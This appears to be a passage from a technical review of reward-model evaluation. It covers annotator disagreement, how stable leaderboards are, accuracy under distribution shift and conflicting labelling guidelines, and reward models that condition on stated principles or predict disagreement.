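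The 9.2% is probably too low for the whole dataset, because pairs on which both groups are unanimous tend to be easier. On the remaining pairs, at least one group is split, so the result depends on how a researcher handles splits. Across five methods, the share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

Yet the six language models ranked in the same order under both groups' labels. The order also held in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable cases. The reversals largely cancel out. For example, if switching between experts and crowdworkers reverses 100 of a language model's results, turning 52 losses into wins and 48 wins into losses, the model gains only four wins.

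Jha then asked how much of this stability was luck. Moving from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours on the leaderboard swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so a gap of 0.8 points, the smallest on the leaderboard, had a 38% chance of reversing, and a gap of 4.3 points would have a 5% chance.

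For longer leaderboards, Jha spread $K$ models evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points from top to bottom. The gap between neighbours is then $g = 20/(K-1)$, and the published results match

$$P(\text{at least one swap}) = 1-\left[1-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right)\right]^{K-1},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Language models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours (points) | Probability that at least one model moves |
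|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.9997 |

The general conclusion that some pair is more likely to swap when more models share the same range is sound, but the exact probabilities are less certain. The formula assumes that changes in win rate are normally distributed and independent between models, and Jha estimated the spread of those changes from only six models. Across the 95% interval for that spread, the 4.3-point threshold would range from about 2.7 to 10.5 points.

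Jha's main check on the formula is also weaker than it looks. Resampling the real pairs changed the rank of at least one model 28% of the time, which matches the formula's result for six evenly spaced models. But the real models are unevenly spaced, with gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and for those gaps the same method gives a probability of about 60%.

These are rankings of language models, not reward models. The closest evidence on models that judge responses comes from three language models that Jha used as annotators. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Qwen3.6-27B came second against the crowd's labels and third against the experts', and Gemma-4 did the reverse. The two differed by at most one point, and Jha scored each on a somewhat different set of pairs, so the swap may well be chance.

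### How large a gap is safe?

Jha's 4.3 points can't be applied directly to reward models, because a reward model's accuracy is not a win rate. When two reward models rank the same response in a pair higher, changing the label raises or lowers both accuracies equally, so only pairs that they rank differently can affect the gap between them.

Let $s$ be the share of all test pairs on which the two reward models choose different responses and the two groups of annotators also prefer different responses. On each of these pairs, changing the annotators moves a point from one model to the other. The leader's advantage can therefore shrink by at most $2s$, so a model that leads by more than $2s$ will stay ahead on that test set.

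Suppose a test has 2,000 pairs, two reward models differ on 20% of them, and the annotators name opposite winners on 9.2% of those. Then $s$ is 1.84%, and no gap above 3.7 points can reverse. This limit assumes that every changed winner counts against the leading model. If a pair's winner is equally likely to change whichever model had won the pair, a three-point lead shrinks to about 2.4 points on average, and any lead above about 1.2 points has at least a 95% chance of surviving.

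A lead that small might be due to chance. With 2,000 pairs, the gap between these two models has a 95% margin of error of about two points, even if the annotators stay the same. In this example, it is reasonable to ignore gaps below two points and trust gaps above four. Between two and four, the order will probably hold unless the new annotators consistently prefer something the trailing model rewards more, such as brevity.

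The largest lead that could disappear grows when annotators disagree more. If they choose opposite winners on 25% of the pairs that separate the two reward models, a lead of up to 10 points could disappear. That rate of disagreement is plausible, since pairs that divide reward models may also divide people. A new guideline can disrupt the ranking more than a new group of annotators under the old guideline, because the votes it reverses tend to change in the same direction, as did the 1,000 refusal votes that Movva and colleagues flipped.

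A developer can measure $s$ without relabelling the whole test. In the example, the two reward models differ on only 400 of the 2,000 pairs, so the developer needs new labels for only those 400 to find out which model the new annotators favour.

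## Does accuracy on one dataset track accuracy on others as reward models improve?

Accuracy on two datasets often rises together as models improve, but it doesn't have to. If the datasets' guidelines conflict on some pairs, a reward model can get better at all the other pairs and still score no higher on the second dataset. A developer who watched only the second score would conclude that the model had stopped improving.

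The best evidence that accuracy on one dataset rises with accuracy on others comes from image classification, where researchers can train thousands of models and people mostly agree on what a picture shows.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on held-out images from its training dataset against its accuracy on images from a shifted dataset. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. Changing the architecture, training for longer or adding training data changed both accuracies, but the classifier stayed close to the line.

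The fit is closest after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where one more percentage point can halve the number of errors.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Classifiers | R² of the line |
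|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A later reproduction, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same classes from another source, CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet photographs | A later reproduction, ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains, can be high even when the two accuracies differ. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287 on the probit scale for CIFAR-10.2. A classifier with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would therefore get about 76% on CIFAR-10.2, and one with 95% would get about 84%.

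Some shifts produce no such line. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% accuracy on tissue samples from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new one. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs lowered R² to 0.44.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which a line must appear. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its class $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs scatter around the point $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, and its accuracy satisfies

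$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The probit of the accuracy thus measures how well the weights line up with $\mu$, the direction that separates the classes. Now let the shift move the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and change the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

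Without the last term, every classifier would lie exactly on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. That term is small when $d$ is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. Miller and colleagues prove that the deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

The model effectively keeps the labelling rule fixed. The odds of each label at a given input can change as the clusters move, but $\alpha$ is positive and $\Delta$ is independent of what the classifiers learned. The shift therefore never moves a recognisable group of inputs from one class to another, as a conflicting guideline would. The experiments have the same limit, since the shifted datasets used compatible labels. For example, frogs have the same label in CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

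Miller and colleagues mention one case in which the labels changed. Accuracy on ImageNet's original labels was also linearly related to accuracy on new annotations that allow several correct labels per image. But accepting a second label for an image is a much smaller change than reversing which response is preferred.

### Classifiers that memorise wrong labels

Higher accuracy on one dataset can go with lower accuracy on another, even when the same labelling rule applies to both, if a model fits noisy training labels exactly. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trace this to features that are irrelevant to the right answer. The relevant features of a mislabelled example point to the correct label, so a classifier can only reproduce the wrong one by relying on irrelevant features. More training data can improve its accuracy on familiar inputs while giving it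 more wrong labels to memorise.

Suppose a linear classifier correctly gives an input a score of 2, and a negative score would be wrong. The classifier also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features. If a shift moves each of these features by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score falls by 5 to −3, and the prediction becomes wrong. With only 20 such features, the score would fall by 1 and the prediction would stay correct. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate that rises with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. The bound holds only if the shift pushes against the classifier's weights on average, and it applies to predictions with small enough margins.

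Their largest experiment used satellite images with 30 kinds of object, in which the region partly predicted the label. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks with different settings. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test. The two accuracies rose together without the noise and also, though less closely, when the researchers kept the noise but stopped training early, used stronger regularisation or chose smaller networks.

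In a simulation with one relevant feature out of 300 and 20% of labels wrong, enlarging the training set kept raising accuracy on familiar inputs and lowering it on shifted ones.

Preference labels are noisy enough to cause concern, but reward models often don't train long enough to memorise them. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs and used each pair only once. The reversal described by Sanyal and colleagues is a greater risk when a developer makes many passes over a small dataset. They did not test reward models, so the size of that risk is unknown.

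### A conflicting guideline flattens the line

Suppose two teams label the same pairs under guidelines A and B, and the winner differs on a share $c$ of them, the conflict share. On a conflicting pair, a reward model that is right under A is wrong under B. If its errors are independent of the conflicts, it has the same accuracy under A, $\text{acc}_A$, on both kinds of pair. Its accuracy under B is then

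$$\text{acc}_B = (1-c)\,\text{acc}_A + c\,(1-\text{acc}_A) = c + (1-2c)\,\text{acc}_A.$$

With a conflict share of 20%, an accuracy of 80% under A becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68% under B.

| Accuracy under A | Under B, $c$ = 10% | Under B, $c$ = 20% | Under B, $c$ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 62% | 54% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 58% |
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 60% |

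The relationship is still linear, but its slope falls from 1 to $1-2c$. At a conflict share of 20%, a model that gains five points of accuracy under A gains three under B. The models rank the same under both, and the two accuracies are still perfectly correlated apart from sampling error. Even a very high correlation between accuracies on two datasets therefore doesn't show that their guidelines agree.

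A team that sees only the two accuracies also can't tell from the slope whether the flattening comes from a different guideline or from noisier labels. The formula would be identical if B's labels were A's labels with a random 20% reversed. On a probit scale, either cause would make the line bend as accuracy under B approaches its limit of 80%.

### Three models that learn guideline A

Independence is a convenient assumption, but a poor description of a reward model that is learning one guideline. Such a model should improve under A on the conflicting pairs too, and every gain there is a loss under B. Let $u$ be its accuracy on the agreed pairs and $v$ its accuracy under A on the conflicting ones. Then

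$$\text{acc}_A=(1-c)\,u+c\,v,\qquad \text{acc}_B=(1-c)\,u+c\,(1-v).$$

The table follows three successive models on a test where the guidelines agree on 80% of pairs and conflict on 20%.

| Model | Agreed pairs | Conflicting pairs, by A | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 85% | 90% | 86% | 70% |
| 3 | 85% | 100% | 88% | 68% |

From model 1 to model 2, accuracy under A rises by 16 points and accuracy under B doesn't change. But model 2 is ten points more accurate on the agreed pairs, which users of either guideline should welcome. This adds eight points to its overall accuracy under B, but it loses eight on the conflicting pairs. Model 3 is no better than model 2 on the agreed pairs. It only matches A's labels more often on the conflicting pairs, so it gains two points under A and loses two under B.

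More generally, accuracy under B rises only if

$$(1-c)\,\Delta u > c\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from one model to the next. At a conflict share of 20%, a ten-point gain on agreed pairs outweighs any gain under A of less than 40 points on conflicting ones.

Further training can't get a model past another limit. Averaging the two accuracies cancels $v$:

$$\frac{\text{acc}_A+\text{acc}_B}{2}=(1-c)\,u+\frac{c}{2}\;\le\;1-\frac{c}{2}.$$

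When the two guidelines conflict on 20% of comparisons, no single ranking can average more than 90% accuracy across both. A model that follows guideline A perfectly scores 100% on A and 80% on B, and a model that sides with each guideline on half of the conflicts scores 90% on both. This limit assumes that annotators always apply their guideline correctly. If only 95% of the labels under each guideline follow it, the maximum average falls to 86%.

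*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that an overall trend can hide an opposite one in real data. The researchers trained 1,800 classifiers to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from another hospital system. Accuracy on the two sources had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 test images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so classifiers that did better on X-rays from the training source tended to do worse on these.

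The negative correlation is less surprising because an algorithm had searched for a subset that had one. To guard against a chance result, Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subset on classifiers that the search had not used. Randomly chosen subsets had strong positive correlations, and the most often misclassified images had weak ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The researchers attribute it to misleading cues, not conflicting labels, but pooling the subset with the rest of the data would hide a reversal from either cause.

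### Changed rules in census and traffic data

Direct evidence on the effect of changed labelling rules comes from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each and compared their accuracy on source and target data. They used DISDE to estimate how much of the loss in accuracy came from a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

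| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from the changed relation | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
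| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits best in the two cases where the inputs account for most of the loss. This would be expected if a changed rule breaks the line, but there are only seven cases, and the researchers constructed the last one artificially. The share of the loss due to a changed rule also doesn't predict the fit closely, since the taxi data have the highest share but a better fit than the other four cases with a large share. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, by another group, reports a linear trend across 15 tabular tasks. A changed rule probably weakens the relation in many cases without always destroying it.

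Teney, Lin and colleagues also found inverse relations outside such tables and deliberately noisy experiments, in several real-world datasets. Earlier studies had almost never reported one.

### Can agreement between models replace labels?

New labels are expensive, so developers would benefit from a way to estimate a reward model's accuracy on a target dataset without them. Baek and colleagues found a way to do this for neural networks that classify images. Their method uses the agreement between two models, which is the share of inputs on which they make the same prediction. Agreement can be measured without labels.

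They noticed that when accuracy on the shifted data lies on a line, agreement usually lies on nearly the same line. For one reproduction of CIFAR-10, the slope was 0.842 for accuracy and 0.857 for agreement. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the source data and on the unlabelled target data.
2. Fit a line through these agreement rates after a probit transform.
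3. Use the slope and intercept of that line to convert each model's known source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

A refined version's estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on that reproduction and 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2. The average error was 5.5 points on the tissue samples from a new hospital, where neither accuracy nor agreement forms a clear line. Baek and colleagues count it as an advantage that users can treat a poor fit between the agreement rates as a warning that the estimate may be unreliable.

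Two reward models would count as agreeing on a pair if they ranked the same response higher. The method would then not detect a changed guideline for the target dataset, because it uses only the source labels and the models' predictions. If a team relabelled every target pair under a new guideline, the estimate would stay the same.

The three models in the example show how large the error can be. Guidelines A and B are applied to the same pairs, so every agreement rate is the same on the "source" and the "target", and the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The line predicts accuracies of 70%, 86% and 88% under B, but the true accuracies are 70%, 70% and 68%. Models 2 and 3 agree on 90% of the conflicting pairs, and under B both are wrong on all of those.

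Agreement between models can mislead even when the rule doesn't change. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement exceeds accuracy when training data contain misleading cues. Models that learned the same cue make the same mistakes, so their agreement looks like reliability. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods that predict accuracy without target labels, likewise found that these methods fail when such cues are strong.

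A reward model trained on the target dataset would contain information about the target guideline, and its disagreements with a source-trained model could help identify likely conflicts. But someone would first have to label part of that dataset to train it.

### What reward models show so far

Liu, Zeng and colleagues made a plot similar to those of Miller and colleagues, comparing 31 reward models' scores on the original RewardBench with their average scores on seven newer benchmarks. The overall relation is positive, but as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, the average scores may rise, fall or stay the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 share a base model or were trained on very similar data.

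The relation looks very different within one family of models. The table gives correlations calculated from the published accuracies on RM-Bench and on the PPE crowd votes. RM-Bench's labels are based on correctness and a refusal rule.

| Reward models | Range on RM-Bench | Range on crowd votes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier models from several developers | 65–75% | 59–64% | 0.17 |
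| Eight models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series | 74–96% | 65–80% | 0.998 |
| The six weakest models in that series | 74–83% | 65–71% | 0.99 |

The eight Skywork models differ in size and base model, but seven were trained on the same 26 million pairs and the eighth on those pairs and some more. Among these models, one that scores ten points higher on RM-Bench scores almost seven points higher on the votes, on average. This is close to accuracy on the line, with a slope below 1. A wider range of scores can't be the main reason for the high correlation, because the correlation is nearly as high among the six weakest models.

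One explanation is that a larger model trained on the same data mostly gets better at predicting a fixed mixture of preferences, while training on a different dataset also changes which response the model scores higher when preferences conflict. Eight models per group are too few to prove this. The crowd votes are also a weak test, because they probably include few disputes over refusals.

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and measured their loss on 12 other test sets as training progressed. With more training pairs, the loss fell steadily on tests with deliberately flawed responses. On questions with a checkable answer, it fell consistently only for the largest model. On three sets of subjective preferences (LMArena votes, HelpSteer2 and a set labelled by GPT-4), it soon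 levelled off or rose.

The researchers suspect that the models' growing preference for substance over style conflicts with what some annotators reward. Their results partly support this. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model overtook the 7-billion one on the LMArena votes, but more training data still brought no improvement, and results on HelpSteer2 hardly changed.

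Loss is also a less direct measure than accuracy here. If 70% of annotators prefer one response and the model ranks it higher, increasing the score difference from 0.85 to 3 raises the average loss from 0.61 to 0.95 but leaves accuracy at 70%. Some of the levelling-off may come from overconfidence on disputed pairs.

In another experiment, which fits the three-model example better, they had successive versions of the 72-billion-parameter reward model choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt in two tests, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. Language models judge both tests, but Arena Hard's instructions ask for helpful, relevant and concise answers, while AlpacaEval's only ask which output people would prefer. Results on Arena Hard kept improving until about 10 million training pairs, but those on AlpacaEval peaked at 0.6 million. The reward model had come to choose shorter responses, which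 AlpacaEval's judge tends to mark down. The tests also use different prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, but it shows that results on one evaluation can stop improving while results on another still improve.

Scores on the source dataset can also stop being informative once they reach the maximum. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, reports that a model trained on one dataset scored 100% on held-out pairs from that dataset but as low as 47.8% on others.

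Adding more target datasets doesn't necessarily settle whether accuracy on one dataset tracks accuracy on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' results on several shifted test sets, controlling for accuracy on the original data. The results were positively correlated for some pairs of test sets and negatively correlated for others, and the sign could change from one language model to another.

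None of these experiments changes the guideline while keeping the pairs fixed, so they don't show how closely reward models' accuracies under two conflicting guidelines rise together.

### Plot agreed and conflicting pairs separately

A team that has labels for the same pairs under both guidelines can avoid the problem in the three-model example by plotting two accuracies for each reward model. The first is accuracy on the pairs where the two labels agree, which measures progress that counts under either guideline. The second is accuracy on the pairs where the labels conflict, scored by guideline A. This moves towards 100% as a model learns A's rule and towards 0% as it learns B's.

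With the three models plotted this way, a reader could see at once that model 2 is a real improvement and that model 3 has only moved further towards A. If a team has published only the two overall accuracies and the conflict share, anyone can recover both values:

$$u=\frac{\text{acc}_A+\text{acc}_B-c}{2(1-c)},\qquad v=\frac12+\frac{\text{acc}_A-\text{acc}_B}{2c}.$$

These formulas require both sets of labels to cover the same pairs. They don't work for two ordinary public datasets, where differences in prompts and responses also contribute to the drop in accuracy from one dataset to the other.

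The conflicting pairs need more than one label each. Suppose the guidelines never conflict, but annotators choose the wrong response 10% of the time under each. The two labels would still differ on 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Either label is equally likely to be wrong on these pairs, so a reward model should score about 50% on them however good it is. Accuracy that moves away from 50% as models improve therefore suggests a real conflict, while accuracy that stays there suggests annotator errors or evenly divided opinion.

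Sample size also limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. In a test of 1,000 pairs, 200 of them conflicting, an accuracy of 85% on the 800 agreed pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, while an accuracy of 50% on the conflicting pairs has a margin of about seven points. To detect small changes in accuracy on the conflicting pairs, a team would have to label more of them.

If nobody has relabelled the pairs, splitting them by a visible feature can serve as a rough substitute. Wang, Lin and colleagues split their StackExchange validation pairs by length. Accuracy on pairs where the longer response had won reached 82% very early in training and then hardly changed, while accuracy on pairs where the shorter one had won started at 57% and kept rising. Almost all of the later improvement therefore came from pairs that went against the usual preference for length. This kind of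 split can't separate conflicting guidelines from disputed labels, but it does show which pairs account for a rising or flat average.

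## Can a reward model follow a stated guideline, or report that people disagree?

Reward models can follow a stated guideline well when it clearly favours one of two responses, but they are less reliable when a request only hints at what the user prefers. Some newer reward models also predict how much people disagree, though so far they identify disputed pairs only moderately better than chance. Giving a reward model the guideline could help with labels that follow a different rule, and predicting disagreement could help with disputed labels.

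### The guideline as part of the input

An ordinary reward model takes only the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ as input, so its score $r(x,y)$ can't fit both a brevity guideline and a completeness guideline on the rice pair. A model that also takes the guideline $g$ as input, with score $r(g,x,y)$, can get both labels right. Changing the guideline then changes the input but not the rule that connects inputs to labels, so concept shift becomes covariate shift, which a better model can overcome.

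Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the remaining error into two parts. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two responses in context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the model's estimate of it. If the model assumes context $\hat c$ when the true one is $c$, then

$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|\;\le\;|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

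The first term is the model's error when it is given the right context. The second term is the effect of assuming the wrong context, and a published guideline can remove this effect.

To measure that error, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 examples in which changing the criterion reverses which of two responses is better. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers nutrition and history, and the second covers economics. The first is better if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better if it is economic impact. Since each response wins under one criterion and loses under the other, a model that doesn't use the criterion gets about 50% accuracy. A second version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

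The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column comes from another team's dataset, where the better response depends on the system prompt (standing instructions to a chatbot).

| Model | No criterion | Criterion | Scenario | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| The same model, trained on reversals | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
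| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

Even ordinary reward models respond to a clear criterion, and training on reversals helps a lot. The scores of 98.5% and 96.2% overstate how well the models follow a criterion, because the training examples came from the same process as the test. The gain of almost 11 points on the other team's data is better evidence that the models can follow criteria beyond their training data. The pairs are also easy by design. In samples of 100, people agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% of those for scenarios.

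A harsher test shows that reward models can largely ignore an instruction. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to LMArena comparisons saying that bad responses should get higher ratings. Without it, both models they tested matched 77% of the votes. A model that fully followed it would reverse its choices and match only 23%. With the instruction, UltraRM, an ordinary reward model, still matched 72%. The model trained on reversals fell to 52%, about halfway to a complete reversal.

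The gains were smaller on existing benchmarks, where the preferred response is often clear without a stated criterion. Adding a description of what each part of RewardBench tests raised the trained model's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.1%. LMArena votes have no guideline, so GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and responses, which raised accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the vote before writing the context, accuracy rose to 90.9%. A context written that way can reveal the vote, so dataset makers would need to finalize their guidelines before they see any labels.

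### Reward models that read principles

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a principle, reason in writing about a list of responses, and then score and rank them. They used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 lists and 150 principles, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. They set aside 50 other principles for a benchmark called RABench. For each test item, language models wrote responses meant to follow a principle, and four language models judged them. The researchers kept an item only if two people both accepted the judges' consensus ranking.

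RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of RABench's pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5% and well above the 71.3% of Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from. Three ordinary reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, RewardAnything's accuracy fell to 67.4%.

That last result shows that the principles matter, but also that a model can do fairly well on RABench without them. Ten language models of differing ability wrote the responses, so some responses were probably better than others under almost any principle. Pitis and colleagues' reversals rule this out, which makes them a cleaner test. GPT-4.1 also had an advantage because it was one of the four judges that supplied the labels.

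On RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues instructed the models to put factual accuracy above style and length, which is close to the benchmark's own rule. RewardAnything scored 86.4% overall and 84.4% on the hard comparisons, while Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% and 74.4% with the same instruction. A written instruction can therefore counteract the preference for elaborate style that lowers accuracy on the hard comparisons, but how well it does so depends on the model's training.

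*R3* (2025) introduces another family of reward models that can work with different rubrics and explain their scores. On standard benchmarks, they matched or beat leading reward models, many of which were trained on about ten times as much data.

### Four responses, each best for one request

Users rarely write out a guideline. More often, their request implies what they want. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models pick up on this, using 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. They built each item in four steps:

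1. They took a prompt from an existing dataset and removed it from consideration if it already assigned the chatbot a role.
2. Language models wrote four responses with clearly different styles. The styles varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.
3. A language model compared the four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the best choice.
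4. Language models paraphrased each new prompt twice, which gave 12 prompts per item.

In one item, the original question is how armed robbery is defined. The right response is terse and highly formal if the user wants a precise legal definition, but casual and wordy if the user is preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

Each response is the right answer to one of the four requests, so judging general quality doesn't help a model score well. A model that always ranked the responses in the same order would choose the best response for one request in four and get half of the pairwise comparisons right. In the table, consistency is the share of cases in which the model ranks the four responses in the same order under all three phrasings of a request.

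| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Same ranking for every request | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

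Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and scoring methods, and the most accurate picked the best of four responses 49.3% of the time. That is almost twice the chance level, so the best models do respond to the request, but they still miss the intended response about half the time. Best-of-four accuracy is lower than pairwise accuracy mostly because there are more responses to choose from, though Zhou and Li treat the gap as a further weakness. If scoring errors follow a normal distribution, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy should pick the best of four about 47% of the time.

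The scoring method mattered more than model size. Large language models that ranked all four responses at once did as well as the best conventional reward model, but their rankings often changed when the request was reworded. When they scored each response separately, they gave many tied scores, which probably lowered their accuracy because ties get no credit in RMGAP. Reasoning was the hardest subject for conventional reward models. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations and explanations of code leave less room for differences in style.

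The results don't show how much of the shortfall comes from weak models and how much from disputed labels. Two language models checked the items, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers inspected a fifth by hand. But the scores have no human baseline, and people might disagree about which of four correct explanations best suits a teenager. The 24 models include neither RewardAnything nor Pitis and colleagues' model, and the largest language models among them date from 2025. The 49.3% is therefore a poor guide to how well a current model trained to follow guidelines could do.

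### What a readable guideline adds to a comparison

A team can test a reward model more fairly across datasets if the model reads guidelines, because they can give it each dataset's rule before measuring accuracy. In the earlier example of two guidelines that conflict on 40% of pairs, a model that had learned only the brevity rule scored 59% on completeness labels. A model that perfectly followed whichever rule it was given would score 95% on both datasets, the highest score possible with their noisy labels.

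A team could also use the same model to estimate the conflict share without new annotators, by running it on the same pairs once under each guideline and counting how often the preferred response changed. The estimate would be too low if the model tended to ignore the guideline, and too high if its choices depended on wording. Running the model with two paraphrases of the same guideline would show how many changes come from wording alone.

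All of this requires a guideline, but Yu and colleagues point out that many public datasets don't document their criteria. Pitis and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They had GPT-4 Turbo label pairs as five invented users would, then infer each user's profile from a few of those labels. With the inferred profile, their reward model matched 64% of the user's other labels after two examples and 76% after 32, compared with 53% without a profile and 80% with the true one. The same approach might recover an unpublished guideline from a small sample of a dataset. It would probably take more examples, though, because real annotators are less consistent than a language model playing one user.

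Labels may also depart from the published guideline, as they did when Anthropic's crowdworkers judged responses with broken links. A reward model that followed the written advice to distrust links would lose accuracy on the pairs where the crowdworkers did not follow it.

### Clear winners on divided pairs

When annotators disagree on a label, a reward model would ideally report that people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models do this. They trained models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the merged label or every annotator's label, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

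One of these models learned to predict HelpSteer2's merged ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When some annotators significantly preferred each response, the difference was 1.34, closer to that for a clear win than to that for a tie. Training on every annotator's label shrank the differences for ties and for pairs where annotators agreed, but a small difference still wasn't a useful sign of disagreement.

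To show this, Zhang and colleagues used the AUROC, which is the same as the AUC described earlier. Here it is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen pair with significantly diverging preferences as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without them. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small score difference as a sign of disagreement. Accuracy in the table is measured against all the individual labels.

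| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

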